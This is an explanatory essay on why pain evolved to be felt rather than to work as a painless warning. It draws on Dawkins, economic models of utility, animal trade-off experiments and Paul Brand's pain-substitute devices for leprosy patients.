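# Why Pain Is Felt: Arguments from the Usefulness of Feelings over Explicit Warnings

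## The question and the argument in outline

The common medical explanation is that pain is an alarm. An animal that notices a burn or a broken bone can pull away, rest the limb and avoid the cause next time. This explains why animals should detect damage, but not why detecting it should hurt. An animal might in principle register a burn as a neutral message, like a line of text on a computer terminal, and act on it. Some biologists and philosophers argue that the hurting is itself useful because, in a world too varied for fixed rules, a feeling guides behaviour better than a message the animal could read and ignore.

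Joseph Heller put the question as a joke in the novel *Catch-22*. The airman Yossarian demands to know why God created pain, and an officer's wife replies that pain warns people of bodily dangers. Yossarian asks why God could not have used a doorbell instead, or a celestial choir, or neon tubes in the forehead. Vacchablogga's *The evolution of pain* (2020) turns the same question on evolution and finds the two obvious answers too quick. Pain informs, but nearly everything else that the senses convey arrives without hurting. Pain also motivates, but so does pleasure: a creature that felt strong pleasure with sound legs and only mild pleasure with broken ones would have a reason to look after its legs. (The post's own guess is that pain can move even a creature too simple to compare how it feels now with how it might feel otherwise.)

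In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), the biologist Richard Dawkins imagines a little red flag that goes up painlessly in the brain whenever an animal damages itself, for example by picking up a red-hot cinder. He asks why this flag would not serve as well as pain. He has no decisive answer, but he suspects that animals would overrule the flag too easily.

Researchers still discuss the question. In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) complain that philosophers and neuroscientists have mostly avoided asking why consciousness evolved at all. The pain researchers Minert and Devor propose that consciousness in its raw form emerged with pain.

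### A hand on a hot stove

Touching a hot stove illustrates most of the terms in this debate. The heat activates thin nerve fibres in the skin, which send signals to the spinal cord. The International Association for the Study of Pain calls this *nociception*, which it defines as the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli, meaning those that damage tissue or threaten to. According to UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, neurons in the spinal cord then pass the signal to motor neurons, and the arm jerks back. This *withdrawal reflex* runs mainly through the spinal cord, although the brain can weaken or strengthen it.

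Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) point out in *The value of consciousness* that when someone touches a hot stove, the hand is already pulling back before the person feels the burn. So the function of felt pain is probably not to get the hand off the stove.

The same association defines *pain* as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling such an experience. Pain needs a working brain, and pain and nociception can each occur without the other. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia, heart rate and blood pressure may rise although the patient feels nothing. After a stroke, some people have pain that is not caused by nociception.

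Pain also has two components. The *sensory component* registers where the pain is, what kind it is and how strong it is, for example a fierce burning in the left palm. The *affective component* is the hurting, or the fact that the person minds the pain. The two usually occur together, but Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, describe conditions in which they separate. People with pain asymbolia report that they register a pain but do not mind it. So do some patients after a cingulotomy, an operation on the anterior cingulate cortex that surgeons have used to treat severe chronic pain.

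*Valence* is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. It depends on more than the stimulus. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) notes that the same meal tastes better to a hungry person than to a full one. Damage does not always feel unpleasant either, since an injury to the brain itself can go unfelt.

*Phenomenal consciousness* means that there is something it is like, for the subject, to be in a state. Philosophers contrast it with access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report. Access consciousness lets the person at the stove say which hand got burned, decide to run cold water over it and remember the episode next week. How the burn feels is the phenomenal part. The Open University's *Introducing consciousness* observes that access is obviously useful, but that it is not obvious what use the feeling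 has. Fitch and colleagues stress that the distinction is conceptual, and that access and feeling may turn out to be two aspects of a single biological phenomenon.

An *explicit signal* reports a fact, such as "left palm, tissue damage", without being pleasant or unpleasant. Something else has to read it and decide what to do. A *control signal* changes behaviour directly, without being read or judged first, and it may or may not be felt. The impulse in the spinal reflex is a control signal that nobody feels. In another example, from the Open University course, engineers could program the robot Cog to pull back its head and say "Ouch!" when someone pokes it in the eye, but the robot might feel nothing.

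The *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) summarises imperativism, the view that a pain works more like a command than a description. Mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, makes this contrast exact. Write S for the state of the world, M for the message and A for the act. A message is predominantly imperative when I(A; M) > I(S; M), meaning that it carries more information about what the animal will do than about what has happened to it. Suppose two kinds of touch can fall on either healthy or inflamed skin, all four combinations are equally likely, and each combination calls for its own act and triggers its own message. The message then carries two bits about the act and only one bit about the kind of touch. All valenced states may satisfy the inequality, as imperativists hold, but it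 includes no condition about feeling, and a spinal reflex can satisfy it too.

Biologists use "function" in two senses, which Fitch and colleagues illustrate with feathers. A trait's *current causal role* is what it does now. An ostrich's wing feathers, for example, may now help with display or temperature control. A trait's *selected function* is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, which for the wing feathers of the ostrich's ancestors was flight. Arguments about why pain evolved use this second sense. A *by-product* is a trait that exists because it comes along with something selected. The Open University compares it to the exhaust from a car's engine.

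Writers on the subject often talk as though somebody had designed pain, but this is shorthand for natural selection. Inherited variants that lead to more surviving offspring become more common, and after enough generations the result looks planned, though there was no planner or foresight. As Dawkins points out, an animal's suffering matters to selection only where it affects survival and reproduction. A painless alarm such as the red flag would therefore not become more common merely because it caused less suffering.

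### The argument, premise by premise

In numbered form the argument runs as follows.

1. An animal's surroundings vary too much for a fixed set of responses to keep it alive.
2. The animal therefore needs internal states that rank its options as better or worse and that it cannot easily disregard.
3. Felt valence does this job better than an explicit signal does.
4. Natural selection therefore favoured animals that feel.

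Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, using a burning building to illustrate premise 1. Automatic breathing keeps the gases in the blood in balance as long as the air has roughly its usual composition, but a fire changes that composition. Trapped animals with only inborn responses would start to act more or less at random. The few that happened to do the right thing would survive, and a new instinct might evolve among their descendants, but this would not help the rest. An animal that feels its suffocation easing or worsening as it moves can change course before it dies. Lacalli (2024) similarly argues in *The function(s) of consciousness* that consciousness allows preprogrammed behaviour to change within a life instead of across generations. He adds that this general benefit does not explain what made consciousness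 adaptive when it first appeared.

The ranking in premise 2 is difficult because needs compete. Solms and colleagues argue that an animal cannot just add them up. If overheating at eight out of ten and suffocation at eight out of ten were interchangeable parts of one total, the animal could lower the total by keeping away from the flames, and then suffocate. The ranking also depends on context. A person may not notice a full bladder during a long lecture, then feel an urgent need to urinate when it ends. Other theorists describe valence as a common currency through which thirst, hunger and fear of a predator compete for control of the next action. These accounts conflict, though perhaps less than they seem to, because Solms and colleagues accept that the animal must ultimately use a single criterion to choose an action, provided that its model of the situation keeps the needs separate.

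The argument depends mostly on premise 3. *The motivational regress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a brain whose planning system receives the readout "Water reserves = 3%". The number alone would not make the planner act. The planner would need a reason to care about water, then a reason to care about staying alive, and so on without end, unless some signals count as good or bad for it from the start. Feelings seem to be signals of that sort. The essay concedes that at this stage it has not shown that only a conscious state could fill this role.

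That concession also affects premise 4. Selection can favour feeling only if feeling affects what animals do. *Epiphenomenalism* is the view that physical processes cause experiences, which then have no physical effects of their own. If it is true, selection could at most have favoured the processes that produce feeling. Selection also acts only on variants that arise. Felt pain might have spread because it was better than no alarm at all, without ever competing against a good unfelt alarm. In *Evolution of Pain*, the philosopher Colin McGinn supposes for the sake of argument that pain serves flexible, voluntary behaviour, such as nursing a broken bone, but he still cannot see why that behaviour has to involve pain.

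### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from this line of thought, and they are easy to run together.

- **The adaptation claim:** the pain system as a whole, from the receptors in the skin to the processing in the brain, exists because it helped animals to survive and reproduce.
- **The efficacy claim:** the hurting does some of the useful work. An animal with everything except the feeling would fare worse.
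- **The identity claim:** the function of a feeling tells us what the feeling is. To be in pain simply is to be in a state that does this job in this way.

Hardly anyone disputes the adaptation claim. Moncoucy and colleagues defend the efficacy claim. They think felt valence was probably selected as a signal of what is good or bad for the organism. They grant that the same processes could in principle run without experience, but they consider this only a logical possibility, or one that would need a different evolutionary history. Solms and colleagues go further and defend the identity claim. They hold that a feeling *is* a valenced, qualitatively distinct, subjective state that takes priority over unfelt states, and that there must be something it is like to be any system that works this way.

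Writers often use evidence for the adaptation claim to support the other two claims. The usual example is congenital insensitivity to pain. People born with it burn themselves, break bones and ruin their joints. Feehly (2021), in *Why Does Pain Hurt?*, concludes that feelings of pain, and not only sensory information, must help to maintain fitness. Derek James, in *Why Bugs are Probably Conscious*, argues similarly that these people can see their injuries and know that injuries are bad, so what they lack must be the feeling. Kolodny and colleagues are more cautious, but also take such cases to strengthen the argument for felt pain.

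But in the form of the condition that Dawkins describes, the patients lack pain receptors in the skin, so they lack both the feeling and everything else those receptors normally set off, including signals that might have steered behaviour without being felt. Their injuries are good evidence that eyesight and general knowledge are a poor substitute for the pain system, but they don't show that the feeling, rather than some other part of that system, normally prevents such injuries.

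Pain asymbolia is a more relevant case, because patients still register the sensation of pain but no longer mind it. Moncoucy and colleagues cite cases in which such patients make no effort to protect themselves, even from a stimulus that could do lasting harm. This is evidence that information about harm is not enough to make people protect themselves. But the lesion that stops patients from minding pain may also destroy the circuits that push a person to act. If so, these cases don't show whether people have to mind pain in order to act on it.

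### A message or a push

The difficulty already appears in Dawkins's original question, which contains two alternatives to pain. One is an admonition, "Don't do that again!" The other is "a painless change in the wiring diagram of the brain", after which the animal doesn't repeat the action. The admonition is an unfelt message that the animal has to take in and weigh, and might disregard. The change in wiring is an unfelt control signal that acts without giving the animal that choice.

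Premise 3 compares felt valence only with the message. Suppose that three creatures have each burned a hand on a stove. The first feels pain and keeps away from stoves afterwards. The second gets a notice of tissue damage, but reaches across the hotplate again when it is hungry enough. The third gets no notice and feels no pain, but from then on its hand veers away from hotplates, more sharply the worse the burn was, and it interrupts whatever it is doing to keep the injured palm from touching anything. The argument favours pain over the second creature's notice, but premise 3 as it stands gives no reason to favour pain over the third creature's unfelt responses.

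Before offering their own theory, Kolodny and colleagues argue that anyone who says fear of fire is useful must show what it adds to a smoke alarm wired straight to an evacuation order. Withdrawal does not need pain, because the reflex handles it, and they hold that later avoidance need not involve experience either. The Open University course extends this worry to all conscious states, since an unconscious state could apparently have the same effects. Philosophers take the idea to its limit by imagining duplicates of us that feel nothing. Fitch and colleagues disagree, arguing that if the painfulness of pain is necessary for learning to avoid the stove, a creature without it would eventually be identifiable by its failure to learn. That premise needs evidence, and comparing pain with a warning light cannot provide it, because the light only conveys a message.

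A defender of the argument can reply to the case of the veering creature in two ways. One is to deny that any unfelt signal could match pain across all the situations an animal meets. This is a claim about engineering, so experiments and working machines can count for or against it. The other is to make the identity claim, which says that a state that did everything pain does would be pain, and which needs a different sort of argument.

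## Why fixed responses fail in an unpredictable environment

Whether an unfelt signal could do everything pain does depends partly on how varied an animal's situations are. Fixed responses work very well in a simple, stable world. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who observed that responses such as freezing have been tested over ages, while reasoned responses have not. If a danger keeps the same form for thousands of generations, animals that respond badly to it leave fewer descendants, and the good response becomes standard.

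Natural selection is slow and gets very little information from each life. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business and finding out only whether the business has gone bankrupt. The owner has made millions of decisions about premises, staff and advertising, and cannot tell from the bankruptcy which of them was the mistake. An animal's survival likewise depends on everything it did. The benefit of a good decision shows up only on average over many lives, so selection can improve a response only if the situation that calls for it keeps recurring.

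### A table of rules or a list of values

Suppose ten hazards and needs matter to an antelope, among them thirst, heat, a lion nearby and an injured foot, and each is either present or absent. They can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a complete set of fixed responses needs a rule for every combination. With twenty hazards and needs, there are 1,048,576 combinations. An antelope that makes one important decision a day for three years makes about 1,100 decisions, so it meets roughly one combination in a thousand. Although every combination may turn up somewhere in a large population, a mutation that improved a single rule would help about one carrier in a thousand, once in its life, so selection would hardly favour it.

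The antelope could instead store ten values, one for each factor. Suppose thirst is worth −6, a lion nearby −7, heat −3 and walking on an injured foot −2. The antelope is thirsty, its foot is injured and there is a lion at the pool. It can drink anyway (−7), stay in the shade and go thirsty (−6), or limp through the sun to another pool (−3 − 2 = −5). Limping to the other pool is the best option. If there is a lion there too, that option falls to −12 and the antelope should stay in the shade. It needs no rule for this combination of factors, even if neither it nor its ancestors have met the combination before. An eleventh factor, such as a calf that has to keep up, would double the table to 2,048 rules but add only one value to the list.

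This saving is smaller than it seems, because the antelope still has to predict what each option will lead to, which it would not have to do with the table.

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares the resources that rules and values require in a similar case. An animal chooses between N foods, which it meets two at a time. A separate rule for every pair means N(N − 1)/2 rules, each using d units of resources. Storing one value per food uses c units each, plus a fixed C units for the extra machinery that compares values, for a total of C + cN. If c = d = 1 and C = 100, the rules for ten foods use 45 units and the values use 110. With sixteen foods the rules use 120 and the values 116, and with fifty they use 1,225 and 150. A creature with few choices to make would therefore gain nothing from a scale of value. The saving also requires the foods to have a consistent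 order, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

The antelope's list requires the stronger condition that the values add, meaning that each factor counts for the same amount whatever else is present. This often fails. A small mammal may survive being cold or being wet, but die of the two together. If the harm is 3 for each alone and 10 for both, the list gives a total of 6 and the animal goes out in the freezing rain. The trapped animal described by Solms and colleagues, which keeps away from the flames and then suffocates, makes the same sort of mistake. Adding a value for each troublesome pair would repair the list, but ten factors form 45 pairs, and an entry for every possible group of factors, including the empty one, brings back all 1,024. So the list stays short only if most factors interact weakly or in a few regular ways.

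The full table is also a weak comparison, because fixed rules can be much simpler. "If a lion is near, run" ignores nine of the ten factors and settles 512 of the 1,024 cases. Ten such rules in order of priority would cover every case except the one in which no factor is present. Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* criticises Robson along these lines, for neglecting specialised mental modules and "fast and frugal" heuristics, which are simple rules that use little information. But an ordered list of rules cannot let several small considerations outweigh a large one. If the lion rule comes first, the antelope runs no matter how far away the lion is or how close the antelope is to dying of thirst. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible as the narrower claim that fixed rules do badly where an animal has to balance many considerations of similar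 weight.

Selection could also supply a fixed rule for learning. Robson describes a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two sources of reward with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some reward early to find out which source was better, and they came within 5 percent of the highest reward any strategy could have achieved. But a rule for learning from success requires something to count as success, so even this alternative depends on valuing some outcomes over others.

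### Goals in place of instructions

In economists' standard principal-agent model, a *principal*, such as the owner of a firm, relies on an *agent*, such as a manager, who knows more about the daily business. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, take up the game theorist Ken Binmore's suggestion that natural selection resembles the principal and the individual animal the agent. The animal has local information, such as where the berries are this week. Its ancestors' experience covers what it could not learn in time, such as the long-run benefits of a mixed diet.

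Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, treat natural selection as a principal that has information that would help its agent, the organism, but no way to pass it on. They consider this perhaps the most important difference from the usual economic problem, in which an owner could simply tell the manager. Selection can, however, shape what the agent wants, which no employer can do.

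An animal that wanted only offspring, and treated food, warmth and an intact skin as means to that end, would choose badly, as Robson and Robalino show with a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An animal that tries each option once, keeps the one that produced more offspring and picks at random after a tie will settle on the worse option a third of the time, because a single life contains too few births to learn from. An animal with an inborn preference for A always chooses the better option and averages 5/3 offspring, against 4/3 for an animal that prefers B. The case for inborn preferences is stronger still with injuries, since an animal that waited to see how a deep wound affected its number of descendants might die before having any.

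Samuelson and Swinkels work out how strong such a preference should be. In their model, an animal decides once whether to take an option, such as eating some food. It succeeds (lives long enough to reproduce) with probability p if it eats and probability q if it doesn't. It estimates p and q from a noisy clue about each. Let Δ = p − q be the true advantage of eating and δ the animal's estimate of Δ. Selection can attach a value of 1 to success and a further value y to the act of eating. The animal then eats whenever y + δ > 0.

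The key condition is that the animal has only one rule for turning clues into estimates. It must use that rule for every clue, reliable or not. Without this restriction selection could produce a perfect reasoner that cared only about success, and eating would not need any value of its own. With it, the best value of y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

The left side is the average true advantage of eating in the cases where the animal is undecided. The equation sets that advantage to zero, so that the animal is undecided only where eating makes no difference on average. The best y is zero only if the animal's estimates are already right, on average, in the cases where it sees no difference between eating and not eating.

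In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's clue about q is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the animal trusts both clues, it leaves too much food uneaten, because the noise often makes abstaining look safer than it is. Here E[Δ | δ = t] = 1/6 + t/2, which is zero at t = −1/3, so the best liking for eating is y = 1/3. An animal with no liking for eating succeeds 50 percent of the time, compared with about 52.5 percent with y = 1/3 and 55.6 percent if it knew the true q. The liking recovers nearly half of the success lost to bad information, without giving the animal any new information.

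Their model also bears on the claim in premise 2 that the animal cannot easily disregard these states. Suppose that E[Δ | δ = t] = a + bt, where b measures how closely the truth follows the animal's estimate. The best y is a/b. With a = 0.2 and b = 1, y is 0.2, and a fairly mild belief that the act is harmful is enough to prevent it. With b = 0.25, y rises to 0.8, and only an extreme belief would prevent it. Samuelson and Swinkels give the examples of trying not to blink, which people can manage for only a few seconds, and trying not to cough at a dinner party after a sip goes down the wrong way. People are unlikely to have good information that they should not blink. An animal that thinks it can safely run on a broken leg is probably wrong too, so by this reasoning the urge to rest the leg should be hard to overrule. Dawkins suspected that animals would overrule a painless red flag too easily.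 The model gives a reason why that would be harmful, but it supports only the need for a strong push, not for a painful one.

The best strength of a feeling can also depend on what is in front of the animal. A hunter may judge well whether a hunt is worth the danger this week but judge poorly whether to pass up meat already at hand, because a famine could follow many years of plenty. Samuelson and Swinkels show that it can then be useful for the hunter to feel worse with an uneaten steak in front of him than with no steak at all. They think this is why cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry.

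Rayo and Robson prove a more general result under stricter assumptions. Let s stand for what the species' history has established and t for what the individual observes. Selection can shape the animal's wants to fit s, but the wants cannot vary with t. There is nevertheless a set of wants that leads the animal to the best action for every combination of s and t. It has the form

utility = offspring + α(x, s),

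where x is the action and α is a liking or dislike for the action itself. The proof assumes, among other things, that each action has diminishing returns and that doing more of one action never makes another less worthwhile. As an illustration they mention evidence that people like the smell of partners whose immune systems are compatible with their own, which benefits the children. Nobody is born knowing about immune compatibility, and a liking for the smell makes the knowledge unnecessary.

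The model in the same paper assumes premise 1. If an animal's wants could depend on everything it observed, an automaton that wanted exactly the right act in each situation would do just as well. Rayo and Robson set this possibility aside with an argument they call speculative, that an animal able to draw inferences is probably more efficient than one with an immense list of built-in responses. Their model explains how selection could work without such a list.

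A scale inside a nervous system also has limited precision. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, model happiness as a measuring instrument for ranking actions, with a reference point that moves as the individual's prospects change. Robson compares the problem to setting the range of a voltmeter. An animal that can tell only whether an option is above or below a threshold, and guesses when two options fall on the same side, makes the fewest mistakes if the threshold is at the median of the options it usually meets. It is then wrong a quarter of the time. With nine thresholds that divide the options into ten equally likely intervals, it is wrong one time in twenty. If the options improve, the thresholds should move up with them. Robson reports that Tremblay and Schultz found this kind of relative response in monkeys. Some neurons fired more for the better of the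 two available rewards, so a middling reward had a stronger effect when the alternative was worse than when the alternative was better.

### A common currency

An animal can compare two foods more easily than it can compare a meal with a warm place to sleep. In 1975 the behavioural scientists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that an animal must rank its priorities and needs a common currency to do so. In *Pleasure the common currency* (1992), the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that this currency is pleasure. On his theory, an animal resolves conflicts between hunger, cold, fatigue and other motivations by doing whatever gives it the most pleasure overall.

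Cabanac and K. G. Johnson had tested the idea in *Analysis of a conflict between palatability and cold exposure in rats* (1983). The rats had ordinary chow in a warm nest, but they went out into the cold, at −15 °C, to eat more appetising food some distance away.

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons and colleagues (2022) let bees choose between feeders heated to 55 °C, a harmful temperature, and unheated feeders marked by a different colour. The heated feeders held a 40 percent sugar solution, while the unheated ones held 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the test. When both kinds held 40 percent, the bees tended to avoid the heated feeders. As the sugar in the unheated feeders got weaker, the bees drank more from the heated ones. Because they relied on colours whose meaning they had learned, they must have weighed the heat against the sugar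 in the brain, and a simple reflex to heat cannot explain their choices.

These experiments are good evidence for premise 2, at least in rats and bees. Heat and sugar share no natural unit, yet the animals traded one for the other at a roughly steady rate. Other work suggests that the scale does not always track the needs it normally serves. According to *On the neural computation of utility*, rats will work for electrical stimulation of certain brain sites, much as they work for food or for a heated nest box in the cold. The stimulation meets no bodily need, and the rats want it even when they are not hungry or thirsty and have just had some.

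The experiments do not show that the currency is pleasure. Cabanac measures pleasure in people by asking them to rate it, but in animals he measures it by what they choose. If getting more pleasure at the hot feeder just means choosing it, then pleasure cannot also independently explain the bee's choice. A bee that computed an unfelt score for each feeder would make the same choices.

### Feeling and the unexpected

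Three recent accounts try to connect the scale to feeling, and all of them start with situations where prepared responses are no longer enough. Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, begin with homeostasis, the regulation that keeps body temperature and similar quantities within safe limits. An overheating animal sweats. When sweating reaches its limit, the animal has to do something voluntary, such as look for shade, and what will work depends on where it is. Solms and Friston propose that the animal registers movement away from a safe level as unpleasant and movement back as pleasant. Each need has its own kind of feeling, which stops once the need is met. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, describes this as an extended form of homeostasis for unpredicted contexts.

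The theory has a mathematical side. The brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and registers the errors. The *precision* of a prediction, written ω, is the inverse of the variance of those errors, and so a measure of how far the brain can rely on it. Solms and Friston relate precision to expected *free energy*, which is roughly how surprising the animal's sensations are likely to be:

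E[F] ≈ −½ log ω.

If the variance of the errors quadruples, precision falls to a quarter and expected free energy rises by ½ log 4, or about 0.69. The theory identifies a rise in expected uncertainty with unpleasure and a fall with pleasure. Suppose an overheated animal walks towards some trees. If it cools down as it expected, it becomes more confident in what it is doing, and relief consists in this gain in confidence. If it gets hotter instead, its confidence drops, it feels worse and it tries something else.

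People often know exactly how much something will hurt, and it still hurts, which is an obvious difficulty for the theory. The proposed answer is that an animal's basic needs work like predictions it cannot give up. On a very hot day, a human body still "expects" a core temperature of about 37 °C, so overheating remains an error even when the person saw it coming. This keeps the theory consistent, but it uses "uncertainty" in a sense far from the ordinary one.

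Solms and Friston find it hard to imagine a system that adapts flexibly to unpredictable surroundings without some way to register changes in its own uncertainty. They grant that this need not involve feeling, just as an animal can get about without legs. They accept that someone could build an organism or a machine with automatic precision settings, and that large parts of the human nervous system already work like this. But they claim that feeling is sufficient for registering these changes, which would explain why evolution kept it once it had appeared.

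In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, the philosophers Newen and Montemayor propose the ALARM theory, which separates basic arousal, a form of consciousness that includes pain, hunger and thirst, from the attentive consciousness of everyday life. On their account, homeostatic regulation normally adjusts slowly, and basic arousal interrupts when some quantity suddenly leaves its tolerable range. To show that basic arousal can occur without ordinary alertness, they cite an experiment on anaesthetised macaques. Electrical stimulation of part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, woke the monkeys enough to react to painful stimuli, but not enough for tasks that demand focused attention. The claim that the monkeys felt pain is an inference from these reactions.

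Newen and Montemayor accept that survival reactions, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove, can occur without consciousness. They say that pain adds four things. It keeps the hand away from the stove afterwards, and it makes the person protect the hand while it heals. It also serves as a general sign of bodily trouble in new situations, where unconscious learning can form only limited associations, and it allows learning from a single event. The first two require only a signal that lasts as long as the injury, felt or not. The other two are stronger reasons for pain to be felt, because they rest on a claim about what unconscious learning in animals cannot do. If the claim is true, it explains why an animal that already had unfelt reflexes would gain from pain. But the claim covers only the unconscious learning that evolution happened to produce, and a better system that learns without feeling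 might not have those limits.

Lacalli credits consciousness with letting behaviour change within a single life. Conditioning can do this too, but he argues that it works only within limits that selection has already set. An animal gets beyond those limits when it can interrupt a prepared sequence of actions because of something it remembers. For example, an animal might smell something that once came just before a frightening experience. The smell would normally draw it closer, but the memory brings back the fear, which slows or stops the approach.

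Lacalli's account divides the work between inheritance and memory, much as Rayo and Robson's model does. Inherited instructions build the circuits that make an injury hurt or a smell frightening, and these reflect what harmed or helped the animal's ancestors. Lacalli calls this inherited part "species memory". The animal's own memory adds what has happened to it during its life. Lacalli also holds that any theory of why consciousness evolved must identify a task that consciousness does better than every possible unconscious mechanism. He thinks such a task must exist, since consciousness did evolve, but that too little is known about neural circuits to identify it yet. A critic who regards consciousness as a by-product would not accept that such a task must exist.

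### Value without feeling

The case for an internal scale of value is strong, and part of it has been proved. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers an animal that must choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs it does not know. The animal can adapt to any distribution of payoffs if it has a simple rule of thumb and a scale based on the rate at which different outcomes produce offspring. Conversely, any rule that does best for every distribution must have this scale implicit in it. "Implicit" means only that the animal chooses as if it had the scale, so the proof applies to any creature or device whose choices fit the pattern, whatever goes on inside it.

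The economists' examples show that the word "utility" implies little about experience. Samuelson and Swinkels say that moths seem to be programmed with a utility for flying towards the light. Robson compares an animal's utilities to the scores that the chess computer Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions because it could not calculate every line of play to the end of the game. These examples help explain why a limited mind would need intermediate goals, but they give no reason to think that the moth or the computer enjoys reaching them.

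Robson believes that human utility is a matter of pleasure and pain, and that it evolved to deal with novelty and complexity. In the later paper, he and Robalino separate this belief from the rest of the theory. Utility can be just a way of describing choices. It can also be "substantive", meaning that it exists as measurable brain activity that drives choice, or "hedonic", meaning that it involves pleasure as well. For substantive utility, Robson and Robalino cite an experiment by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) on two monkeys. The experimenters first had each monkey choose between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice, and used its choices to work out how much it valued different amounts. They then gave the monkeys juice unexpectedly, and the firing of dopamine neurons increased with the amount, closely matching those values. Robson and Robalino regard the evidence for hedonic utility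 as less complete. The firing rates would fit the monkeys' choices whether or not the monkeys enjoyed the juice.

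## Warning lights, artificial alarms and the absence of pain

An unfelt scale of value could rank an animal's options, so anyone who thinks pain has to hurt must name a further advantage of hurting. The usual suggestion is that a feeling is harder to ignore than a message. Car owners do ignore messages. James cites a 2024 survey in which 49 percent of drivers had a dashboard warning light on, and a poll of 2,000 American car owners in which about a third said they would wait "as long as possible" before going to a garage. The comparison with pain is loose, since a driver who ignores the light usually risks a repair bill rather than a serious injury.

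### Why an animal might overrule a mild alarm

Dawkins starts from the conflicts people have with themselves. Someone can be hungry but want to be slim, or be angry and afraid at the same time, and will usually act on the stronger impulse. A painless red flag in the brain would be just one more impulse, and a mild one. Torture victims may endure great pain before they betray their comrades or their country, and people would hold out more often if they had only a flag to resist. But natural selection does not favour animals that sacrifice themselves for a country or an ideology, because doing so does not leave them more descendants. It should therefore favour an alarm that is hard to overrule, such as pain.

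He then imagines mutants who feel no pain and rely on the flag. He says they would make excellent spies because torture wouldn't work on them, though torturers would soon stop using it. But he doubts that the mutants would survive better in the wild than rivals who felt pain. He offers all this only as "one intriguing possibility".

Dawkins argues in a 2026 essay that an animal given only a painless warning might ignore lethal bee stings to get honey, so pain has to be "unimpeachably painful". Why Evolution Is True's *Dawkins* (2026) quotes the essay at length.

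Selection does not favour dying for an ideology, but it can favour enduring a few stings for honey, because an animal that does so may leave more offspring than one that flees from the first bee. So Dawkins goes too far when he writes that selection would favour red flags only if animals never overruled them. A thirsty antelope with a sore foot would not walk to the only water if it had an alarm it could never overrule. It needs an alarm it can overrule only when something more important is at stake. The bumblebees that drank from painfully hot feeders when the cooler ones held weak sugar solution seem to have had such an alarm.

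In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern gives another reason why a message might not be enough, which is that the animal may be wrong about what is best. In 2005 the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella imagined a nervous system in which whatever is best overall feels good, so that running across burning desert sand to reach water would be pleasant. If the sand were hotter than the animal expected, or there were no water on the other side, an animal that enjoyed every step would have nothing to correct it until its feet were ruined. A neutral message has a similar weakness, because the animal would decide how seriously to take it using the same judgement that produced the bad plan. An alarm is therefore most useful when its force does not depend on what the animal currently thinks of its plan.

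### Brand's substitute for pain

The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build an alarm for people who could no longer feel pain. According to the International Leprosy Association's *Dr Paul Wilson Brand*, he began working in India in 1946, when most people believed that leprosy made hands and feet rot away. He argued that the disease destroys nerves, and that patients lose fingers and toes because wounds they don't feel become infected. In 1966 he moved to the leprosy hospital at Carville, Louisiana.

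In *The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), Brand recounts applying for a US government grant to develop "A Practical Substitute for Pain". The National Institutes of Health, which had received applications to reduce pain but never to create it, funded the project. One of the engineers joked that healthy people would want the device too, since it would have the good parts of pain without the bad.

Engineers at Louisiana State University made thin metal discs, smaller than a shirt button, whose electrical resistance changed under pressure. The team then had to decide how much pressure should set off these sensors. It is safe to grip a fork but not broken glass. A few steps do no harm to a numb foot, but thousands can, and so can a constant pressure of only one pound per square inch. A healthy nervous system also changes its thresholds. An inflamed finger becomes about ten times as sensitive to pain,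 which discourages people from using it while it heals. The sensors could not adjust this way, so the team settled for fixed thresholds and designed a glove and a sock with several sensors in them.

The sensors cost about $450 each and lasted a week or two in normal use. A patient could wear out a $2,000 sock on one long walk around the hospital grounds. Short circuits set off false alarms. Before long the patients worried more about protecting the sensors than about protecting themselves.

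Brand's team first used sound as a warning. *An experimental device to provide substitute tactile sensation from the anaesthetic hand* (Pfeiffer, Rhode and Fabric, 1969) had already described a device that turned pressure on a numb hand into a tone that varied with the pressure. Brand's version, which resembled a hearing aid, hummed at normal pressures, buzzed when there was slight danger and gave a piercing noise when the danger was real. A patient with a damaged hand would turn a screwdriver too hard, hear the piercing noise, decide that the glove was giving another false signal and keep turning. The team also tried blinking lights, but patients ignored those for the same reason.

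His engineering partner, Professor Tims, concluded that the device would never protect anybody "unless the signal really hurts". One of Tims's students built a small battery-powered coil that gave a harmless but painful electric shock. The team taped it into the armpit, where patients could still feel pain because leprosy usually spares the warmer parts of the body. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to resent the shocks as punishment for breaking a rule. They did not react as though a hand was in danger, perhaps because the pain was in the armpit.

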